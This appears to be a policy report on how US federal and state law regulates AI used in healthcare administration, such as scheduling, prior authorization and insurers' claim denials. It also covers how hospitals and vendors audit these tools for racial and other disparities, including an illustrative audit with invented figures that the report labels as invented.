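Removing the ban on discriminatory effects matters most for administrative software, because the disparities it causes are usually unintended. Under the old regulations, officials could have asked whether a hospital had a good reason to rank patients by predicted cost, and whether another method would have served the same purpose with less harm. Predicting health along with cost was such a method. Officials would now have to show that someone meant to disadvantage Black patients, and nothing in the 2019 study suggests that anyone did.

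Removing the permission to consider race could affect a hospital trying to fix a disparity. The race-aware schedule that Samorani and colleagues tested was already legally risky, and a clinic can no longer cite this provision in its defence.

Statistics can still help prove a case. HHS says it will consider disparities along with other evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination. A 30% longer wait for Black patients at a clinic would probably not be enough on its own, but it could support a case if, for example, emails showed that managers had chosen the double-booking rule to discourage Black patients from coming.

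Showing that managers knew about a disparity and did nothing is usually not enough to prove intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If a hospital's managers read the 2019 study and keep using their cost score because it is cheap, that would probably not count as intent under this test.

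Even before July, patients could not sue to enforce the old standard. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, though they can sue over intentional discrimination. Patients with disparate-impact complaints had to rely on the government to act. The July rule removes that option too, so LeadingAge describes people with such claims as effectively without recourse under Title VI.

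### The argument over the change

HHS argues that the old regulations went beyond the statute, which it reads as banning only intentional discrimination. It also says the regulations encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions based on race to avoid trouble with regulators. Paula Stannard, who directs the Office for Civil Rights, said HHS would not pressure doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". In the rule, HHS also cites constitutional concerns, confusion and the cost of compliance. The Department of Justice (2025) had given similar reasons when it ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI regulations.

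Sara Rosenbaum, a health law professor at George Washington University, responded to the earlier change by pointing out that Title VI forbids "discrimination" and does not mention intent (Rosenbaum, 2026). The officials who wrote the first regulations, soon after Congress passed the law, understood it to cover harmful effects as well. Rosenbaum also argues that this standard made health programmes more inclusive, for example by encouraging them to provide interpreters and put services in neglected areas. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, adds that communities could use the standard to challenge delays and reduced access without proving intent.

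Rosenbaum is right about the statute's wording, but the Supreme Court's reading favours HHS. In *Sandoval*, the Court said that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, but it assumed, without deciding, that agencies could go further in their regulations. The decision therefore did not force HHS to end the old standard.

The concern about sorting people by race applies more to a race-aware schedule than to a new prediction target, which does not require using anyone's race. A rule against discriminatory effects would often have led hospitals to choose better targets, which also help white patients who have trouble getting care.

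### What is unsettled about Section 1557

The July rule changed the Title VI regulations but not Section 1557's own regulations. It is unclear whether an unintended racial disparity can still violate Section 1557.

The text of Section 1557's regulations can be read either way on whether they prohibit discriminatory effects without intent. The regulations, as published in the eCFR, require hospitals and insurers to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which no longer include a ban on discriminatory effects. But under the Section 1557 regulations, these specific prohibitions do not limit the general ban on discrimination. The duty to reduce the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use" also makes more sense if effects count, since software has no intentions. Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557.

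A hospital probably faces little risk for now of federal action over an unintended racial disparity, because the office that would bring the case has just rejected the legal theory behind it. A later administration could disagree, and the courts may eventually have to decide.

The change also did not affect HHS's regulations on disability, age or sex. A disabled person who lost home-care hours because of a formula may therefore have a stronger federal claim than a Black patient who was passed over because of a cost score.

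### Federal rules on insurers' decisions

When a health plan refuses to pay for care, the rules that apply depend on the type of coverage. Three neighbours in Los Angeles who were refused payment for the same kind of rehabilitation stay would each fall under different rules if one had Medicare Advantage, one was covered by an employer that pays its workers' claims itself, and one had bought her own policy.

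Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on each patient's individual circumstances. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 forbid insurers to use an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. A health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The federal Medicare agency enforces these rules. They do not specifically require insurers to tell patients that they used AI.

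Under these rules, an insurer could not stop paying for a nursing facility just because a patient had reached the length of stay predicted from similar patients. The Senate's figures cover denials made before the 2023 regulations, so they do not show whether the regulations work. In 2024, HHS also proposed rules on bias in the AI that Medicare Advantage insurers use, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. Traditional Medicare is testing AI for some prior authorization decisions in six states, in a pilot called WISeR.

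For the neighbour with employer coverage, a federal law called ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of her claim. The Department of Labor enforces the law but has not explained what that phrase means when an insurer uses AI. It did sue a large claims administrator, accusing it of denying claims in bulk without checking whether each patient needed the care. The case, which may not have involved AI, ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate patients. ERISA generally exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in such a plan.

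Medicaid has no federal rule specifically about automated prior authorization. If a private insurer runs a state's Medicaid plan, a person with suitable expertise must make any decision to deny care, and the state can require more in its contract.

### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

State law protects people who buy their own health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review whether care is medically necessary, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care on those grounds. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and cannot rely only on group data.

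Insurers in California must describe their use of AI in their written policies and let regulators inspect the tools. They must also review the tools periodically and revise them to keep them accurate. The state's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce the law.

Other states have passed similar laws. KFF reports that Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial based on medical necessity. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated review system at any time. Washington forbids AI tools that discriminate against members "directly or indirectly", a ban that might cover some unintended disparities that HHS will no longer pursue under Title VI.

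State legislators introduced 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026, and six became law, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Alabama and Minnesota now forbid insurers to deny prior authorization or coverage using AI alone, and Colorado and Georgia will do so from January 2027. Alabama and Minnesota also require insurers to tell members when they use AI in these reviews, as Utah will from January 2027. Minnesota requires insurers to tell the state too, and Colorado will do the same.

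These laws would stop software from denying care by itself, but the large Medicare Advantage insurers already say their software cannot do that. The laws do less about software's influence on human decisions, such as through a higher threshold for automatic approval or a forecast that leads to more frequent reviews.

A legal requirement for human review also does not guarantee that the review is careful. In the 2024 civil rights rule, HHS cites a 2023 ProPublica investigation that reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected claims without reading them. California's requirement to consider the individual patient addresses this problem more directly, but to check compliance, regulators would need to see how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

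Some states also regulate billing and payment. Indiana restricts insurers' use of AI to pay claims at a lower level than the doctor billed, and Illinois will require a physician-led review of such cuts from 2028. Indiana also prohibits hospitals and clinics from using AI to submit a claim unless the treating provider or someone else involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it.

### Regulators' guidance to insurers

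Insurance regulators in many states have relied on existing law instead of waiting for new statutes. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, and according to KFF, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. Under this guidance, insurers should write down how they use AI and control the risk of harm, and decisions made with AI must still comply with laws against unfair practices and illegal discrimination.

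The bulletin lets regulators ask for information about how an insurer or its vendor developed, tested and audited a model, and about the model's results. A regulator could use this information to find out whether patients with shorter forecasts lose coverage earlier, which the plaintiffs in the Lokken case will struggle to do. But the bulletin does not require a doctor to review denials, and it covers only state-regulated insurance, which leaves out self-funded employer plans.

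Congress could override some of these state protections. The Trump administration has proposed a national AI law that would displace "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general consumer protection laws. It is unclear whether it would displace a state law about insurers' reviews.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and organizations using those systems to assess their impact. It was due to take effect in June 2026.

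Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law effectively made developers consider race and sex when designing their systems. This argument resembles HHS's argument about Title VI. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Manatt Health explains that organizations must still tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions, but a prominent notice on a public website is generally enough. The attorney general enforces the law as part of the state's consumer protection framework.

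The Colorado law exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and companies that handle patient data for them. These include hospitals, insurers and most of their software vendors. A Colorado hospital can therefore use predicted no-shows to decide which patients to double-book without having to post a notice under this law.

The exemption does not apply when an organization uses the technology for employment decisions or to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, so the law covers software that screens patients for charity care. This limit is sensible because a patient whom the software misses may not know that she could have applied.

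### Which rules cover a hospital's own software

The table compares the main rules. "No AI rule" means the law has no requirement specific to AI, although insurers usually have to explain a denial.

| Rule | Who must review a denial | What organizations must disclose about AI | Who enforces it | Does it cover hospitals' own scheduling or allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools | No named reviewer | Nothing to patients | HHS Office for Civil Rights | Allocation of care, often; scheduling, usually not |
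| Medicare Advantage rules | Health care professional | No AI rule | Federal Medicare agency | No |
| ERISA, for self-funded employer plans | No AI rule | No AI rule | Department of Labor | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Physician or other qualified professional | Its use, in written policies | Two state insurance regulators | No |
| Alabama and Minnesota laws of 2026 | A person | Its use, to members, and in Minnesota also to the state | State regulators | No |
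| State guidance based on the model bulletin | No named reviewer | Information to regulators on request | State insurance regulators | No |
| Colorado's AI law | Nobody, where the health care exemption applies | Its use in deciding financial assistance | State attorney general | No, except for financial assistance |

Most of the new rules concern insurers' denials, which is understandable because a denial is a definite decision that a patient receives in writing and can appeal. A patient in a double-booked slot still gets an appointment but waits longer, and a patient excluded by a care-management score may never hear that the programme exists.

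General state laws might fill part of the gap. Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general advised companies that the state's consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws apply to AI. A state could argue that a clinic acts unfairly if it always gives the same patients the worst slots without telling them. The state would first need the clinic's scores and booking records.

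## How hospitals and insurers test their own systems

Hospitals and insurers hold the scores and records that an investigator would have to ask for, so they are well placed to check whether their software unfairly delays or refuses care. Most hospitals report testing at least some of their models, but it is much less clear that they test the administrative ones.

### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association's survey asks hospitals that use predictive AI how many of their models they evaluate.

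| What hospitals evaluated | All or most models, 2023 | Some or a few, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or a few, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Performance after introduction | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

In 2024, 74% of these hospitals evaluated at least some models for bias, almost the same as in 2023 (73%), but more of them tested all or most of their models.

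A lower figure, 44%, is widely quoted from a study of the 2023 answers. It is the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias, and another 29% tested some or a few. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, left out this second group in summarizing the study as showing that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated their tools for bias. The study's figure for accuracy testing is 61%, slightly below the 63% in the table, perhaps because the two analyses treated missing answers differently.

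In 2024, only about 5% of respondents said their hospital did not evaluate models for bias. Another 21% did not know whether it did.

The survey asks about all of a hospital's models together, so its results do not separate administrative models from clinical ones. A hospital with eight clinical models and four administrative ones could test only the clinical ones and still truthfully answer that it tests "most" of its models.

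Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 answers, thinks administrative tools get less scrutiny than clinical ones. Nong told Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, that hospitals have lawyers and quality teams watching for clinical mistakes, but nothing comparable for scheduling and billing. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Nong had earlier interviewed staff at 13 academic medical centres, only four of which described considering equity when they approved AI. Some centres had a committee that reviewed every tool, while others left the decision to one person.

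The survey also does not show how hospitals evaluated their models. One hospital might compare predicted costs with actual costs, a test that the biased care-management score would have passed. Another might spend months comparing blood tests among patients with the same score. Both would give the same survey answer. The results do not show how large a gap a hospital would tolerate, or whether it has ever rejected or changed a model after testing it.

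### How software escapes internal review

In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI made a dedicated committee responsible for evaluating it, and 60% gave some of the responsibility to department heads, who may have wanted the software themselves. A finance director can also buy a payment-likelihood score as part of a billing contract without anyone treating it as an AI project. It is unclear how many tools never reach a committee.

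Software that reaches a hospital's review committee may get only a brief look if the hospital considers it low-risk. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* (2026), an online handbook for academic medical centres, puts scheduling software in the lowest of three tiers. A department that wants such software has to notify the committee but can skip the full review. The handbook requires a model card and an early assessment of the effect on equity only for the higher tiers.

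The handbook is not an official standard, but other guidance also sorts software this way. The Pan American Health Organization's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026) puts "administrative automation" in its bottom tier and "resource allocation systems" in its top tier. Software that offers cancelled appointments to people on a waiting list fits both descriptions, so its tier could depend on how a department words its request.

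CHAI (2026), a coalition of health systems, technology companies and others, released a new version of its risk tool in September after trying it on uses that included patient scheduling. The tool rates software as low, medium or high risk under two headings, "Life & Patient Safety" and "Technology & Data". Neither heading is specifically about access to care, though a hospital could treat a long delay as a safety risk. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* lists 57 checks for new AI products, of which 16 apply to every vendor and the rest depend on the product's risk rating.

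A vendor can also change software after a hospital has approved it. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, advises hospitals to set up a way for vendors to tell them about updates that might need an extra check. The handbook is stricter and recommends that hospitals treat an unannounced update as a safety event, then review the software as they would a new tool. But if a hospital didn't fully review a scheduling tool the first time, it has no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

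### Is scheduling low-risk?

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) use automated patient scheduling as an example of a system that needs only light supervision. They judge a system's risk by combining its influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. For scheduling, they rate the influence as medium and the consequences as low, which makes the risk low to medium. The software can therefore run on its own while people watch for anomalies.

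The rating for influence seems too low. Kandikatla and Radeljić justify it by saying that scheduling software does not make safety-critical decisions, but that reason concerns consequences, which are rated separately. They define influence as the extent to which the software's output shapes the outcome, so software that books appointments without anyone's approval has a lot of influence. Changing the influence rating to high would raise the overall risk to medium, even if the rating for consequences stayed low.

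Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the consequences of scheduling errors as low because they may cause delays or missed appointments but are unlikely to harm patients directly. That rating is reasonable when a routine check-up moves by two days, but not when a patient with a suspicious lump waits two more months. They also want assessors to consider how easily someone could detect an error before it does harm. This can be difficult with scheduling, because a patient who waits too long for a first appointment may not know that anything went wrong.

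Their example of bank lending makes the low rating harder to defend. They rate the influence of loan-approval software as high because it affects people's access to credit, and they want a loan officer to make the final decision. Scheduling software similarly affects patients' access to doctors. If its consequences were rated medium and its influence high, its overall risk would be medium-high, the same as their rating for software that predicts which students will struggle.

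Watching for anomalies would not help much either, because a day with several double-booked patients looks normal. A clerk might notice that the software had booked a patient for 3 a.m., but would need months of records to see that it kept double-booking patients from the same group.

Some scheduling software is low-risk, such as a program that assigns rooms after the clinic has fixed every appointment. Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that risk comes from how an organization uses a system, not from the system itself. A hospital following that principle would rate each use separately, giving double-booking based on predicted no-shows a higher risk rating than reminder calls based on the same predictions.

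### A worked audit

Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, found that American hospitals had no standard procedure for checking whether AI would worsen inequities. They helped develop one, but warned that most hospitals might lack the staff and data it requires. A hospital can still do a smaller audit of one decision.

The auditor first describes the decision precisely enough to test. "We use AI for referrals" is too vague. For example, a heart clinic's software might score each referral from 0 to 100. Patients who score 60 or more get an appointment within two weeks, and the others join the ordinary list unless staff move them up. The clinic can also send a referral back without offering an appointment.

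Next, the auditor needs an outcome that the software does not influence. The auditor could ask two heart specialists to read each referral, along with test results from before the software scored it, and judge whether the patient needed an urgent appointment. The specialists would not see the score, the patient's group or the clinic's decision. Time to diagnosis would be a poor choice of outcome, because patients seen sooner also get diagnosed sooner. Where an outcome is missing because the patient never got care, the clinic may need random exceptions like those described earlier.

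The auditor then compares patients from different groups who have the same score, focusing on those near the threshold, because a small error there changes who gets the urgent appointment. The table shows invented results for 1,600 patients.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference, B minus A (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 60–69: needed an urgent appointment | 104 of 400 (26%) | 144 of 400 (36%) | 10 points (4 to 16) |
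| Score 50–59: needed an urgent appointment | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 10 points (4 to 16) |
| Score 50–59: clinic sent the referral back | 20 of 400 (5%) | 28 of 400 (7%) | 2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Score 50–59: average wait, if accepted | 40 days | 47 days | 7 days (3 to 11) |
| Score 50–59 and urgent: staff moved the patient up | 40 of 80 (50%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | −15 points (−29 to −1) |

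The confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the sample. For two percentages, it is approximately

(*p*_B − *p*_A) ± 1.96 × √[*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B],

where *p* is each group's percentage, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of patients. The interval for waiting times assumes a standard deviation of 30 days in each group.

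In both score ranges, patients in group B were more likely to need an urgent appointment than patients in group A with similar scores. The intervals for these differences exclude zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, and the score probably underestimates how urgent group B's cases are. Group B patients just below the threshold also seem to have needed urgent appointments more often than group A patients just above it (30% against 26%). But the interval for that difference runs from −2 to 10 percentage points, so the auditor would need more cases to confirm it.

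The auditor also measures delay and refusal, because patients experience both. Accepted patients in group B waited about a week longer than those in group A. The clinic also sent back a slightly larger share of group B's referrals, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The data are consistent with equal refusal rates, but also with a gap of five percentage points.

The last row shows the effect of staff overrides. The software had left 80 urgent patients in group A and 120 in group B below the threshold. Staff moved up half of those in group A but only about a third of those in group B, leaving 40 and 78. The overrides helped patients in both groups, but group B went from having 1.5 times as many urgent patients below the threshold as group A to having almost twice as many.

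Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison whenever the clinic moves the threshold or the vendor updates the model. Two versions can be equally accurate overall but favour different people, so it is useful to run the same old referrals through both and list the patients who fall above the threshold in one but below it in the other. This might reveal the effects of a change like the untested one that affected the UK's liver rankings in 2019 before it reached any patient.

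Small hospitals will struggle to get clear answers from an audit. With 100 patients in each cell instead of 400, the same ten-point gap in urgent need would have an interval from −2 to 22, which includes zero. Small clinics that use the same software could pool their results, or the vendor could run the audit across its customers. McDill reports that better-funded hospitals that build their own models are already more likely to evaluate them, so leaving each hospital to audit alone could put the others further behind.

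### Anterior's test of its authorization software

Anterior, a company that automates prior authorization, has published an evaluation of its own product. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) describes software that uses language models to compare a patient's records with an insurer's guidelines. The software recommends either approving a request or escalating it to a person, and never recommends a denial.

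The evaluation covered 7,166 real requests under 27 guidelines. Experienced nurses also reviewed every request and decided whether to approve or escalate it. Selvaraj and colleagues counted the software as wrong when it approved a request that the nurse would have escalated or escalated one that the nurse would have approved.

They compared error rates rather than approval rates, because medical guidelines can lead to legitimate differences in approval between groups. For example, older patients may meet the criteria for an operation more often than younger ones. They decided in advance that a gap in error rates of less than five percentage points would be too small to matter.

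| Groups compared | Requests | Error rates | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.74 to 0.65) |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.69 to 0.71) |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.82 to 3.68) |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | 0.1 (−2.55 to 2.83) |

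These results are good evidence that the total error rate differs little by sex or age. The evidence on race is much weaker because the records included the patient's race in only 13% of cases. The test had only about a 50% chance of detecting a five-point gap between white and non-white patients. When the researchers adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, the interval for race extended beyond five points. They rightly call this result inconclusive.

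The five-point tolerance is generous when the software is wrong only about 6% of the time. One group could have an error rate of 6% and another almost 11%, and the gap would still count as too small to matter. The measured gaps for sex and age are much smaller, but another vendor could use the same tolerance to excuse a serious disparity.

More seriously, the total combines two errors with opposite effects on patients. A wrong approval gets the patient care sooner, while a needless escalation makes the patient wait. Suppose the software makes 60 errors per 1,000 requests in each of two groups. The first group has 50 needless escalations and 10 wrong approvals, and the second has 10 needless escalations and 50 wrong approvals. The error rates are identical, but patients in the first group face five times as many needless delays. The published comparisons do not separate the two kinds of error.

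The evaluation also treated the nurses' decisions as correct. If the nurses escalated too many requests from one group, software that copied them perfectly would have an error rate of zero for every group. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may be biased. An independent panel like the one in the heart clinic example would reduce this problem. The evaluation did not measure how long patients waited or how many the insurer eventually refused.

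All three authors work for Anterior, which has an interest in a good result. They took some sensible precautions, such as testing one fixed version of the software on a fixed set of cases. But the company chose the cases, the measure of error and the tolerance, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. The authors conclude that such systems need routine, independent audits. Their paper is still more informative than a hospital's answer to a survey, because readers can see exactly what the company tested and dispute it.

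### Does human review catch the errors?

Insurers and hospitals often cite human review as the main safeguard, but the evidence that it works is limited and mostly indirect. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green, who argued in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that requiring oversight can make faulty systems look legitimate. They also mention the "moral crumple zone", in which the human reviewer takes the blame for a failure that the software caused.

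Reviewers can err by trusting software too much or by ignoring it. According to the handbook for academic medical centres, when clinical systems send many vague alerts, clinicians override more than 90% of the alerts and important warnings get lost. A high override rate can therefore mean that reviewers are careful or that they have stopped paying attention.

Doctors worry that AI will also make them worse at checking it. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, reports that 88% of respondents to an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors were concerned about losing skills. The survey did not test whether their skills had declined.

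Earlier cases suggest that human review may be a weak check on these systems. Doctors who saw the biased care-management score did little to correct the racial disparity, and Cigna's doctors reportedly rejected claims without reading them. But neither case shows what share of a system's errors reviewers catch.

An override rate can set an upper limit on the share of software errors that reviewers catch. If software is wrong in 6% of cases and reviewers change its recommendation in 3%, they catch at most half of its errors. If only half of their changes are right, they catch a quarter of the errors and introduce new ones in 1.5% of all cases. An insurer that reports only how often reviewers disagree with its software doesn't show whether the reviewers were right.

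An insurer could directly test whether reviewers catch the software's errors by mixing old cases with known answers into their normal work and attaching a deliberately wrong recommendation to some of them. No patient would be at risk, because the cases would already be closed. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 such errors, the true rate at which they catch them would probably be between 30% and 50%. The insurer could also give some reviewers the same cases without a recommendation, to find out whether the software makes them more or less accurate.

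### The Joint Commission's voluntary certification

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits American hospitals, began certifying hospitals and health systems for responsible use of AI. The certification covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It is voluntary and does not certify individual products, so it shows that a hospital has a process for managing AI but not that its model for predicting missed appointments is fair.

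Hackensack Meridian Health, a health system in New Jersey, was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. According to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the assessor picked a tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data used to evaluate it and the reasons for its risk rating. The assessor then asked staff how they used it. This is better than a survey because a hospital that claims to test its software has to produce the results.

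The certification seems to cover administrative tools. The Joint Commission built the programme on 2025 guidance that defines health AI to include scheduling, billing, coding and prior authorization. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) also describes using AI in both its operations and its clinical care. But Digital Health Insights' example of a user is a clinical one, an emergency nurse who treats a tool's output like another test result.

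The guidance is unclear about how closely hospitals should monitor administrative tools. It recommends frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, but says that those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks can be checked periodically". It also tells hospitals to look for bias especially in tools that may limit access to care. Double-booking software is administrative and may limit access, so a hospital could follow the guidance and still check the software rarely.

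Insurers and technology companies can also seek accreditation from another body, URAC. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, reports that URAC accredited its first three companies for health care AI in August.

The Joint Commission's approach also depends on which tools the assessor examines. If a hospital's inventory lists 100 tools, 20 of them administrative, and an assessor picks five at random, there is about a 32% chance that none of the five is administrative. The Joint Commission could fix this by always including at least one scheduling, billing or allocation tool. A payment score that the finance office bought on its own would be harder to catch, because the assessor can only pick from the tools that the hospital has listed.
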